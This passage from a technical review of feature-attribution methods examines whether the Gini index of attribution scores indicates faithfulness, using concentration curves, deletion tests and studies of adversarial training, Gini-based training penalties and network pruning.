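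Standard methods can produce such pairs. Take a linear model with weights (1, 2, 4) and the input (8, 2, 0.5). The gradient attribution is just the weights, (1, 2, 4). Occlusion with zeros multiplies each weight by its input, giving (8, 4, 2). These are the gradient values doubled and in reverse order, so both attributions have a Gini index of 0.29 but rank the features in opposite orders. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that for a linear model the occlusion order gives the best deletion score when removal means setting a feature to zero. When removal means adding random noise between 0 and 1, they find that the gradient order is best. The noise result needs a small correction, because such noise is positive on average and raises the output wherever the weight is positive. With positive weights, the gradient order therefore produces the largest rise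 first, not the largest fall. The better attribution still depends on how the researcher removes features, while the Gini index is the same for both.

Squaring does the opposite. Like the softmax in Gomez and colleagues' exercise, it changes the sizes of the scores but keeps their order, so the result of every ranking test stays the same. The scores (3, 3, 2, 1, 1) become (9, 9, 4, 1, 1), and the Gini index rises from 0.24 to 0.40. Other positive powers also preserve the order. As the power approaches zero, the Gini index of any set of positive scores approaches 0. As the power grows, the index approaches its maximum of 1 − 1/d if a single feature has the highest score. A ranking without ties is therefore compatible with almost any level of concentration.

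Magnitude tests can distinguish squared scores from the originals, but which set does better depends on the model's effects. Suppose the measured effects are (3, 3, 2, 1, 1), the original scores equal them, and the infidelity test removes one feature at random. The original scores then have an infidelity of 0. The squared scores, rescaled to the same total of 10, are about (3.75, 3.75, 1.67, 0.42, 0.42) and have an infidelity of 0.38. If the effects had instead equaled the rescaled squares, the squared scores would have an infidelity of 0 and the originals 0.38. A test based on linear correlation would barely distinguish the two sets of scores in either case, because their correlation is 0.994.

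RISE, the random-masking method, can rank features identically to occlusion but produce less concentrated scores. Picard and colleagues derive its scores for a linear model when masks leave each feature visible half the time. Each score is half the feature's effect plus a constant shared by all features. With effects of (0, 0, 1, 1, 8) and no intercept, the RISE scores are (5, 5, 5.5, 5.5, 9). Their Gini index is 0.11, compared with 0.68 for occlusion. Subtracting the lowest score from all of them, a common step when displaying a heat map, raises the RISE index to 0.68. A reported difference in concentration between the two methods could come entirely from whether that step was applied.

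### Ranking one quantity by another

The attribution concentration curve does not take the effects into account. Similarly, a Lorenz curve of income shows how unequally people share income, but not whether richer people are healthier. To study that, a researcher has to rank people by income and add up their health in that order.

Kakwani (1977), in *Applications of Lorenz Curves in Economic Analysis*, extended the Lorenz curve to relationships of this kind between different economic variables. O'Donnell, O'Neill and colleagues (2016), in *conindex*, call the result a concentration curve, "the bivariate analogue of the Lorenz curve". By these definitions, the attribution concentration curve is a Lorenz curve, because it sorts the scores by their own size, but it starts from the largest score instead of the smallest. *Gini Score under Ties and Case Weights* (2025) uses the same largest-first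 form for machine-learning predictions.

The effect concentration curve is a concentration curve in the economists' sense. Write eᵢ for the measured effect of feature i, E for the sum of the effects, and π(1), π(2), … for the features from highest to lowest attribution. The curve is

K(k/d) = (e_π(1) + e_π(2) + … + e_π(k)) / E

The concentration curve at k gives the share of the total effect that belongs to the k features the attribution ranks highest. The order of features with tied scores is arbitrary. Jann (2016), in *Estimating Lorenz and concentration curves*, suggests giving each tied feature its group's average effect, which removes the ambiguity.

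If no effect is negative, the curve has simple limits. The top k features can never hold more than the k largest effects, so the upper limit is the concentration curve of the effects ranked by themselves. A ranking that puts the smallest effects first reaches the lower limit, which is the Lorenz curve of the effects. Under a random ranking every feature has a k/d chance of landing in the top k, so the expected curve is the diagonal, however concentrated the effects are. For the effects (0, 0, 1, 1, 8):

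| Ranking | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 4 | All 5 | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact attribution (0, 0, 1, 1, 8) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Random, on average | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| Shuffled attribution (8, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1 | −0.52 |
| Worst possible | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 | −0.68 |

The last column is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal, counted as negative where the curve runs below the diagonal. O'Donnell and colleagues define this concentration index for health and income, and note that it equals the Gini index when the variable used for ranking is also the one being summed. For attributions, the index therefore ranges from minus to plus the Gini index of the effects. The two attributions that the ordinary Gini index could not distinguish differ by 1.2 on this index.

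A ranking can have an index of zero without being random. O'Donnell and colleagues warn that a curve can cross the diagonal and have equal areas on the two sides. For example, an attribution might rank five features whose effects, from the top down, are 4, 0, 1, 2 and 3. It finds the most important feature but puts the other four in exactly the wrong order. This ranking would still work well for someone who only needs the top feature.

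The effect curve still depends only on the ranking, so squaring the scores leaves it unchanged. Drawing it with the attribution concentration curve, which does depend on the scores' relative sizes, fixes this. Researchers who evaluate numerical predictions already use such a pair, the Lorenz curve of the predictions and the concentration curve of the actual outcomes ranked by prediction. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) credits Denuit and Trufin with observing that the two curves coincide when the predictions are mean-calibrated, meaning that the average outcome among cases with the same prediction equals that prediction.

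For a single attribution with no tied or negative scores, the converse also holds. Each step of the attribution curve is one feature's share of the attribution mass, and the matching step of the effect curve is the same feature's share of the total effect. If the curves agree at every point, all of the shares agree. For the squared scores above, compared with effects of (3, 3, 2, 1, 1), the top two features hold 75% of the attribution mass and 60% of the effect. The attribution curve lies above the effect curve until the last feature, so the squared scores exaggerate how much the model depends on its leading features.

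### The deletion curve turned upside down

For an additive model, meaning one whose output is a constant plus a separate contribution from each feature, the effect concentration curve is a familiar object. Removing a feature always lowers the output by that feature's effect, whatever else is missing. After the top k features have gone, the output is

f(x) − E × K(k/d)

E is the total drop in output from the intact input to the empty baseline, so rescaling the output to run from 1 down to 0 gives a deletion curve of exactly 1 − K(k/d), the effect concentration curve turned upside down. An insertion test with the same baseline gives K. For the exact attribution in the table, the rescaled deletion curve is 1, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0, 0.

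Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, reached an equivalent formula from the direction of the tests. They measure the area between the curve and a straight line joining its endpoints. For an additive function of n features, with Δⱼ for the change in output caused by the j-th feature in the ranking, that area is

ABC = Σⱼ ((n + 1)/2 − j) × Δⱼ

The area weights early features positively and late ones negatively, and its expected value is zero for a random order. Dividing it by half of n × E gives the concentration index used in health economics. Researchers in the two fields seem to have arrived at the same number independently.

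The identity also holds when some effects are negative, as long as the total is positive, though K can then rise above 1 before returning to 1. The attribution concentration curve ranks features by absolute score, but a deletion test usually removes them by signed score, highest first. A feature with strong evidence against the prediction therefore comes early in the curve but last in the deletion test.

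The area under the rescaled deletion curve is (1 − c)/2, where c is the concentration index of the effects ranked by attribution. The lowest possible area is therefore (1 − Gₑ)/2, where Gₑ is the Gini index of the effects themselves. If every feature has the same effect, no attribution can get the area below 0.5. With effects of (0, 0, 1, 1, 8), a perfect ranking gives an area of 0.16.

This can mislead anyone who correlates concentration with deletion scores over many inputs. Suppose three images have effects with Gini indices of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a method explains all three perfectly. The attributions have the same Gini indices, and the deletion areas are 0.4, 0.25 and 0.1. Concentration and deletion score are perfectly correlated because the model relied on fewer features in some images than in others, even though the explanations are equally faithful. A fair comparison must either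 hold the prediction fixed and vary the method, or divide each concentration index by its maximum, Gₑ.

### When features interact

Neural networks are not additive, so the identity can fail badly. In the earlier product model, x₁x₂, each feature has a measured effect of 1, so the effects sum to 2 although the output can only fall by 1. The effect concentration curve reaches 0.5 after one feature, so its upside-down version implies that half the output remains after that feature is removed, when in fact none does. Redefining each effect as the drop in output when the feature is removed in ranked order would restore the identity, but the effects would then change with the ranking, and sorting a fixed list of effects would no longer give the upper limit.

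Hama and colleagues show how interactions enter in general. They split the change in output into a term Δᵤ for every set u of features, covering single features, pairs and larger groups. A group's term is whatever change remains after accounting for all of its smaller subsets. With the output summed over all steps of the curve, the total is

AUC = Σᵤ (n − ⌈u⌉ + 1) × Δᵤ

where ⌈u⌉ is the position of the last member of u in the ranking. An interaction contributes nothing until its final member has changed. A good insertion order therefore has to do more than put large individual effects first. It should also complete helpful combinations early and leave at least one member of each harmful combination until late.

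This can make a correct attribution score lower than another ranking. In Hama and colleagues' example, three features have individual terms of 3, 2 and 1, and the first two also share an interaction term A. Setting A = −1.5, which makes those two features partly redundant, gives Shapley values of 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Inserting the features in that order yields an area of 11. Swapping the second and third features raises it to 11.5, because the negative interaction then takes effect only at the last insertion. Even exact Shapley values therefore do not always give the best ranking for the insertion curve. Hama and colleagues do not treat this as a fault in either the Shapley values or the area, since the two weight interactions differently.

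Sometimes no single ranking gives the best set of features at every size. Let f = 2x₃ + 5x₁x₂, with every feature at 1 and a baseline of zero. The best single feature to restore is x₃, which raises the output to 2, but the best pair is x₁ and x₂, which raises it to 5 and leaves out x₃. Møller and colleagues state the condition that rules this out, which is that the best set of n features must always lie inside the best set of n + 1. When it holds, the ranking with the best insertion area also gives the best set of every size. Additivity guarantees the condition, but a network that detects combinations of features may well violate it. A concentration curve uses one ranking for all values of k, so when the condition fails, it cannot match the best selection at every point.

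Interactions also make the diagonal an unreliable reference for random rankings. For the product of two numbers, both possible orders give a deletion area of 0.25, so even a random ranking scores much better than the 0.5 expected in an additive model. A more reliable baseline comes from making the same replacements once in the order of the ranking and once in reverse. Hama and colleagues prove that the area between the two curves then has an expected value of zero under random ranking, with or without interactions.

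Curvature in the output causes a milder problem. Many classifiers compute an additive-looking score, the logit, and convert it into a probability. Suppose the logit is 5 for the full input and −5 for the empty one, and the features' effects on it are (8, 1, 1, 0, 0). Removing the top feature leaves 20% of the logit's range but only 4% of the probability's. With effects of (3, 3, 2, 1, 1), removing one of the top features leaves 70% of the logit's range and 89% of the probability's. Hama and colleagues show that when the logit is additive, the best order is the same on both scales. The shape of the curve still differs between the scales, so a deletion curve drawn from probabilities is a poor guide to how concentrated the effects are.

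### How concentrated a faithful attribution should be

In an additive model with non-negative effects, a perfectly calibrated attribution has the same Gini index as the effects. For a model that uses 100 features equally, that index is 0. An attribution that puts everything on one of those features has an index of 0.99 and misplaces 99% of the mass. A deletion test would not reveal the error, because deleting 100 equal effects in any order produces the same straight line. A faithful method should therefore match the concentration of the effects, since one that maximizes concentration will be wrong about any model that spreads its reliance across features.

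A mismatch in concentration even puts a number on the error. Moving a share δ of the attribution mass from one set of features to another changes the Gini index by at most 2δ(d − 1)/d, which is the change from moving it across the entire ranking. Writing Gₐ for the Gini index of the attribution, it follows that

misplaced share of mass ≥ |Gₐ − Gₑ| / (2(1 − 1/d))

With many features, the right-hand side is about half the gap between the two indices. If the effects have an index of 0.4 and the attribution has one of 0.9, at least a quarter of the attribution mass is on the wrong features. A small gap does not imply that little mass is misplaced. The shuffled attribution (8, 1, 1, 0, 0) has no gap and misplaces 90% of its mass. Computing the bound also requires Gₑ, which the attribution alone does not determine.

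### Redundant features and empty scores

When features are redundant, the correct shares can be unclear. Let f = max(x₁, x₂), with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero. Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, while removing both brings it to 0. The attribution (1, 0) has a Gini index of 0.5, the maximum for two features, and (0.5, 0.5) has an index of 0. Yet both attributions have the same deletion curve (1, 1, 0) and the same insertion curve (0, 1, 1). Both single-feature effects are zero, so the effect concentration curve is undefined.

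Infidelity does separate the two attributions. If the perturbation is equally likely to remove x₁ alone, x₂ alone or both, the true drops in output are 0, 0 and 1. The even split then has an infidelity of 1/6 and the concentrated attribution 1/3. The lowest possible infidelity is 1/9, reached by the scores (1/3, 1/3). The even split also respects the model's symmetry and matches the Shapley values. The concentrated attribution can be defended as a short sufficient reason, because x₁ alone is enough to produce the output, but it misleads a reader who takes the zero to mean that x₂ plays no part.

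*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that this inference is unsafe in general. People are especially likely to draw it from concentrated attributions, since most of their scores are near zero. The paper considers methods that satisfy completeness and also give each feature of an additive model the score it would get on its own, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP do. For model classes about as flexible as ordinary neural networks, it proves that no test based on such scores can beat random guessing, in the worst case over models, at determining how the output responds to a feature near the given input. A simple example is f(x) = x − x² at x = 1 with a baseline of 0. The output is 0 at both points, so Integrated Gradients gives the feature a score of 0, but lowering x to 0.9 raises the output to 0.09.

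A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the inference fails in practice, but Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average over random polynomial models and on eight standard datasets. The mistake could matter in a clinical trials study they cite, where researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, which most methods describe correctly.

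Redundancy in the training data raises a further difficulty. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study collinear features, which are correlated and so carry overlapping information. They prove that no ranking of such features can be faithful to the trained model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness of Integrated Gradients. If two features are interchangeable, one training run can produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run an equally good model that relies more on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model must therefore change between runs. If it stays the same, it is unfaithful to one of the models unless it declares a tie, which makes it incomplete.

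The degree of concentration depends on the kind of model. For Lasso, a linear regression whose penalty drives weak coefficients to zero, Caraker and colleagues give an infinite ratio between the favoured feature's score and its twin's at any positive correlation. For gradient-boosted trees, they give a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation, or about 5 at ρ = 0.9. Their experiments led them to add a factor that softens this formula. The impossibility result is better supported than the ratio for boosted trees, which rests on added assumptions about how the trees divide their splits. The impossibility proof takes four lines, and they checked it with the Lean proof assistant.

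Their theorem concerns importance over a whole dataset and across retrained models, so it does not settle how to explain max(x₁, x₂), a single fixed model that uses both features. It does show that a concentrated attribution can be entirely faithful and still depend on the random seed. If one Lasso run keeps only the first of two duplicate columns and another keeps only the second, the faithful attributions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average, (0.5, 0.5), describes neither model but better summarizes what the data support. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 25 models and accept the resulting ties. Whether the sharper explanation is preferable depends on whether the question is about a particular model or about the data.

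### When higher concentration would mean higher faithfulness

There are conditions under which concentration would be a good proxy, and they are not absurd. Suppose the model is additive and relies on a few features, and that the attribution ranks those features correctly. Suppose also that its only error is a faint haze spread evenly over the whole input. If q is the vector of true effect shares and u gives every feature a share of 1/d, the attribution shares are

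p = (1 − ε)q + εu

where ε is the proportion of haze. Mixing in equal shares does not change the order, and for a fixed order the Gini index is a weighted sum of the shares. The haze has a Gini index of 0, so

Gₐ = (1 − ε)Gₑ

The misplaced share of the mass is proportional to ε. Within this family of attributions, faithfulness always rises with the Gini index, and the most concentrated attribution is exactly right. This is the strongest argument that small scattered scores are noise and that a method without them is better.

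The argument depends on the form of the error. Here are four attributions for a model with effect shares of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0):

| Attribution shares | Error | Gini | Misplaced mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0) | None | 0.68 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.15, 0.15, 0.1, 0.1) | Half the mass is an even haze | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| (0.4, 0.05, 0.05, 0, 0.5) | Half the mass is on one irrelevant feature | 0.54 | 0.50 |
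| (0.97, 0.015, 0.015, 0, 0) | Squared scores | 0.78 | 0.17 |

Anyone choosing by Gini index would pick the squared scores over the exact ones. They would also pick the attribution with half its mass on an irrelevant feature over the hazy one, even though the hazy one misplaces less mass and ranks the features correctly. Errors on a single feature are plausible. For example, a method that responds to edges in an image might give a high score to a sharp border that doesn't affect the model's output.

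The proxy also reverses when the model relies on many features to a similar degree. If all the effects are equal, any error raises the Gini index, so the least concentrated attribution is the most faithful. More generally, the proxy works only if the effects are more concentrated than the noise. If a model has many features whose effects have a Gini index of 0.24, uniform random scores, with an index of about 1/3, would look more concentrated than a perfect attribution.

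A researcher can measure whether a given model meets the sparsity condition. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 patches has 196 of them, so 197 runs of the model give the output for the intact image and the effect of removing each patch on its own. Bilodeau and colleagues also favour querying the model directly once the question is precise enough. If the model is roughly additive over the patches, the same 197 outputs also give the effect concentration curve of any attribution for that image, which makes the proxy unnecessary.

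## Experiments that change the model

A higher Gini index indicates a more faithful attribution only under special conditions, one of which is that the model relies on few features. A researcher can try to create such a model by changing how it learns, then apply the same explanation method to check whether its attributions become more concentrated. The Gini index rises in many of these experiments. However, a new model has new measured effects, so its attributions should change too, and a rise may show only that the attributions reflect the change in the model.

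### Why adversarial training removes weak features

In a paper first posted in 2018 and published in 2020, Chalasani and colleagues studied adversarial training, which makes a model resistant to small malicious changes in its input. Before each weight update, the procedure shifts every feature of the training example by up to ε, in the direction that most increases the model's loss. The model then trains on the altered example.

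Their main theorem covers one-layer models such as logistic regression, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the products to get a score. In these models, the worst possible shift moves each feature by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score for the correct label by ε × Σ|wᵢ|. Each unit of weight therefore lowers that score by ε, but it also adds the feature's strength aᵢ on average. This strength is the average of yxᵢ, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and the feature's zero point lies midway between its two class averages. Under the worst shift, a weight raises the average score only if its feature is stronger than ε.

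The theorem expresses this as a rate of change during training. For a feature that is independent of the others once the label is known, and whose weight has the correct sign,

average change in |wᵢ| per step ≤ g × (aᵢ − ε)

where g is the average slope of the loss. The slope is never negative and tends to be largest early in training, when errors are large. Take ε = 0.1, g = 1 and two features with strengths of 0.5 and 0.05. The limits on their growth are 0.4 and −0.05, so the second weight must shrink on average. Under ordinary training, where ε = 0, its limit would be 0.05, and nothing would force it down. A weight that starts at exactly zero still moves away from zero at the rate g × aᵢ, even when the feature is weak, and the adversarial shifts then push it back. We should therefore expect many tiny weights rather than exact zeros.

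Chalasani and colleagues note that their result describes only the average effect of a single idealised training step, because the final weights are much harder to analyse. The result also extends to groups of features, which may be correlated with each other but must be independent, given the label, of everything outside the group. Pixels in a photograph would rarely satisfy that condition.

A second result connects the weights to the attribution. For a one-layer model f and a baseline x′, Integrated Gradients has the closed form

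IGᵢ = [f(x) − f(x′)] × wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)

Only the term wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) differs between features, so a weight close to zero normally gives a score close to zero. Unequal weights can still give equal scores. For example, with weights of (4, 1), an input of (1, 4) and a zero baseline, both features get the same score.

The same term is exactly how much the model's score falls when feature i returns to its baseline value. For a one-layer model, the shares of the attribution therefore equal the shares of the measured effects on that score, however the model was trained. If adversarial training changes those effects from (3, 3, 2, 1, 1) to (8, 1, 1, 0, 0), the Gini index of the attribution rises from 0.24 to 0.68. The area under the rescaled deletion curve also improves, falling from 0.38 to 0.16. Both attributions are exactly right, so faithfulness has not improved. In the one setting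 where the theorem applies, the gain in concentration comes entirely from the change in the model.

Chalasani and colleagues also proved that, for these models, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with an added penalty on unstable explanations. Integrated Gradients, computed on the loss, gives each feature a score for its share of the change in loss between an input and a nearby point. The penalty is the largest sum of the absolute scores for any point within ε of the input. At the worst point, all the scores have the same sign, so by completeness their absolute values add up to the increase in loss that the adversarial shift causes. Adversarial training therefore favours concise and stable explanations, but neither property is a test of faithfulness.

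### Gini gains and accuracy lost

The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, so Chalasani and colleagues tested those by experiment. They trained convolutional networks on the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They also trained logistic regressions on two tables of data, Mushroom to predict whether a mushroom is edible and Spambase to predict whether an email is spam from 57 numerical attributes.

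For each dataset, they compared an ordinary model with one trained adversarially and one trained with L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. They computed attributions with Integrated Gradients and, for two of the image datasets, also with DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values for neural networks. The gains and losses below are relative to the ordinary model.

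| Dataset | Method | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, L1 | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Integrated Gradients | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| MNIST | DeepSHAP | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.007 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Integrated Gradients | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | DeepSHAP | 0.08 | 4.7% | 0.003 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
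| Mushroom | Integrated Gradients | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase | Integrated Gradients | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

If a map spread its mass equally over some of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image and gave the rest none, a Gini gain of 0.06 would mean that 47 fewer pixels share the mass. That would be a large change for a map that started with 100 such pixels and a modest one for a map that started with 500. In Spambase, under the same assumption, a gain of 0.17 would mean about ten fewer attributes.

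Chalasani and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as little or none. That is fair for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the 4.7% loss on Fashion-MNIST is large enough to matter. The CIFAR-10 result is the most convincing in the table because adversarial training increased concentration more than L1 did and reduced accuracy less. Training time is a possible confounder on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the adversarial models trained for 100,000 steps and the others for 25,000. It probably doesn't explain the result, since the gain also appears on CIFAR-10, for which the paper gives a single schedule of 70,000 steps.

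In the logistic regressions, L1 regularisation performs almost as well as adversarial training. On Mushroom the two are nearly tied. On Spambase the Gini gain from L1 is 0.02 smaller, but accuracy falls by only 0.1% instead of 0.9%, a trade-off many users would prefer. The similarity is unsurprising because both methods penalise the sum of absolute weights. L1 regularisation adds this penalty to the loss at a fixed rate. Adversarial training puts it inside the loss function, so it affects the weights less as the model's errors shrink.

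In the deep networks, L1 achieves only 4% to 27% of the adversarial gain, depending on the dataset and method. Chalasani and colleagues conclude that attribution sparsity in deep networks doesn't necessarily come from sparse weights. One likely reason is that a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image. Setting some of a filter's weights to zero simplifies the filter, but the network can still respond to every pixel.

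None of these experiments measured faithfulness. For the two logistic regressions, the closed form guarantees that the attributions track the model's score exactly. This is consistent with the supplement, where Chalasani and colleagues averaged the impact of each Mushroom feature over the test set and found that several features that mattered to the ordinary model had essentially no impact on the adversarially trained one. The image networks have no such guarantee. Their attributions may be sparser because the networks use fewer pixels, or because Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP behave differently on adversarially trained networks.

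### The Gini index as a training penalty

Adversarial training concentrates attributions as a side effect. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, made concentration part of the training objective. Their model minimises its prediction loss plus λΩ, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and

Ω = −Σᵢ Σⱼ |φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ| / (p × Σᵢ φ̄ᵢ) = −2G

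Here p is the number of features and φ̄ᵢ is the average absolute attribution of feature i over the dataset. For average scores of (8, 1, 1, 0, 0), the differences over all ordered pairs sum to 68. Dividing by 5 × 10 gives 1.36, which is twice the Gini index of 0.68. Lowering Ω therefore raises the index. The printed formula uses n, the paper's symbol for the number of samples, where it should use p. This error only rescales the penalty, and tuning λ compensates for that.

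The attributions come from expected gradients, which avoids choosing a single baseline by averaging Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from the training data. It also needs little enough compute to use during training, because one random baseline per example works once the errors average out over many steps.

Erion and colleagues had a good reason to prefer the Gini index to an L1 penalty on the weights. An L1 penalty depends on the total size of the weights, so it is larger for a weight of w on one feature than for a weight of w/(2p) on each of p features. It can therefore favour a model that puts a small weight on every feature. The Gini index depends only on how unequal the scores are, not on their overall size.

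They tested the penalty on a health survey of 13,000 patients, with 35 variables that expand to 118 features when each category gets its own column. They trained a small neural network on only 100 patients to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years later, used another 100 to tune the penalty, and tested on the rest. They repeated this 200 times with new random samples. They measured prediction by ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died.

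The Gini penalty produced both the best predictions and the most concentrated attributions among the established penalties they compared. Paired t-tests over the 200 repeats gave the following statistics in its favour, with larger values indicating a more consistent advantage:

| Compared with | ROC-AUC (t) | Gini index (t) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 on all weights | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| L1 on expected gradients | 11.5 | 34.0 |
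| Gini penalty on plain gradients | 15.1 | 12.6 |
| No penalty | 22.2 | 45.8 |

These statistics measure how consistently the penalty did better across random training samples, not the size of its advantage. All the repeats use the same survey, and their test sets overlap almost completely, so the result is weak evidence about other data. Adding an L1 term to the Gini penalty made no significant difference to either measure.

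The advantage in concentration is partly circular, since the penalty trains the network to maximise the same index that the comparison uses. The higher ROC-AUC is more informative because it shows that training changed the model's predictions as well as its attributions. But it doesn't show that concentration caused the improvement, since the Gini penalty on plain gradients also produced sparser models, and they predicted no better than models with standard weight penalties.

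The penalty acts on scores averaged over the dataset, so it favours a model that uses the same few features for everyone. A model that relied on one blood test for some patients and a different one for others could have highly concentrated individual attributions and still incur a larger penalty. The penalty is appropriate for reducing the number of lab tests ordered, an aim Erion and colleagues mention. It would be wrong for image networks, where the important pixels differ from image to image.

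Training on attributions can also create loopholes. In a separate image experiment, Erion and colleagues penalised differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. A network could satisfy this penalty by scaling all its attributions towards zero without changing any prediction, so they standardised each attribution map before computing the penalty. Rescaling does not change the Gini index, but training on that index leaves other loopholes.

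They also compared expected gradients with Integrated Gradients on 18 scores from removal tests with correlated synthetic data, and expected gradients did better on 17. This supports the method in general but doesn't validate the attributions of a network whose attributions were optimized to meet a target throughout training.

### Pruned networks

Pruning changes a model more directly, by deleting weights. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18, an image network, on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They deleted the smallest weights across the whole network, reset the remaining weights to their initial values and retrained, repeating the cycle until 70% of the weights were gone. Accuracy barely changed, from 84.15% before pruning to between 83.08% (with 10% of the weights gone) and 85.58% (with 30%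 gone) afterward.

Unlike the two earlier studies, this one measured faithfulness alongside the Gini index. It used ROAD (Remove and Debias), a deletion test that fills the removed pixels with estimates from neighbouring pixels, which keeps the altered image closer to a natural one. The researchers removed the highest-scoring pixels first and recorded accuracy over the test images. They summarised each accuracy curve by the area above it, so a larger area means a faster fall in accuracy.

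The two measures peak at different levels of pruning:

| | Plain gradients | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index peaks at | about 10% pruned | about 20% pruned |
| ROAD score peaks at | 20% pruned | 50–70% pruned |

For plain gradients, the Gini index and ROAD score peak at similar pruning levels, and the ROAD score stays above the unpruned network's at higher levels. The two measures separate much more clearly for Integrated Gradients. Up to 20% pruning, the Gini index rises while the ROAD score hardly changes, and the first few pixel removals can hurt accuracy slightly less than in the unpruned network. The ROAD score improves beyond 30%, after the Gini index has stopped rising. Suwal and colleagues describe concentration at this later stage inconsistently, as a plateau in the main results and as a loss of sparsity in the abstract. On either description, the most concentrated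 Integrated Gradients maps do not have the best faithfulness score.

They also extracted recurring visual patterns that the network used to recognise parachutes. At 10–20% pruning, these were mostly canopies and stripes against the sky. By 70%, most of the patterns mixed in unrelated textures, text or buildings. This evidence is weak because it comes from visual inspection of a single class, but it suggests one possible explanation for the split. If the heavily pruned network uses a mix of unrelated cues, a faithful map of it should look less tidy.

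The second pruning study found an even weaker connection. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise traffic signs in two datasets, LISA (American) and GTSRB (German). They pruned 10–20% of each network before or after training, and compared the pruned networks with ones trained ordinarily or adversarially. The table shows the change in Gini index for Integrated Gradients, relative to the ordinary network. "Layered" pruning removes whole filters or channels, while the other two kinds remove individual weights.

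| | Adversarial | Individual weights, layer by layer | Individual weights, whole network | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA, pruned before training | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| LISA, pruned after training, then fine-tuned | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| GTSRB, pruned before training | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| GTSRB, pruned after training, then fine-tuned | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

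The adversarial networks involve no pruning, so their figures repeat. None of the pruned networks in the table has a higher Gini index than the ordinary one. Results are similar for plain gradients and SmoothGrad, where pruning raises the index by at most 0.01. Even so, the paper lists greater sparsity among the benefits of pruning. Suwal and colleagues argue that the maps from pruned networks look clearer and follow the outlines of objects better, which the Gini index fails to capture. That could be true, because the index ignores where the scores lie, but it is a claim about plausibility rather than faithfulness.

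For plain gradients on LISA, all but one of the pruned networks did better than the ordinary network on the ROAD test, because they lost accuracy faster as the top-ranked pixels were removed, especially over the first 40% of removals. Most of these networks had Gini indices equal to or slightly below the ordinary network's, so the faithfulness score improved without any gain in concentration. The network with layered pruning before training, which did not improve on the ROAD test, also had by far the largest fall in Gini index (0.21 for plain gradients) and the lowest accuracy, at 91.3% compared with 97.6% for the ordinary network.

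The LISA figures also contradict the earlier finding that adversarial training concentrates attributions, so the effect evidently doesn't occur in every deep network. Image size can't explain the difference. Suwal and colleagues suggest that the effect holds for larger images, citing Chalasani and colleagues for results on ImageNet, but that study used no ImageNet pictures, and its images were only 28 or 32 pixels wide. A stronger adversary didn't remove the difference either. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 still left the Gini index for Integrated Gradients 0.03 below its level under ordinary training.

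### Telling a sparser model from a sparser attribution

A steeper deletion curve is hard to interpret when the model has changed. A network that relies on fewer pixels will lose accuracy faster under an equally good ranking, as the one-layer example showed. A pruned network might also be more fragile and lose accuracy quickly whichever pixels are removed. Repeating the test with each network's ranking reversed would help separate fragility from good ranking, because a fragile network would lose accuracy quickly in both orders.

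Training against the attributions adds another possibility, which the three small models below illustrate. Suppose two features are always equal in the training data, so the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). All three models output 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1), so no test on such data can tell them apart. The attributions are Integrated Gradients at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0).

| Model | Attribution | Gini index | Drop when x₁ is set to 0 | Drop when x₂ is set to 0 |
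|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ − (x₁ − x₂)² | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

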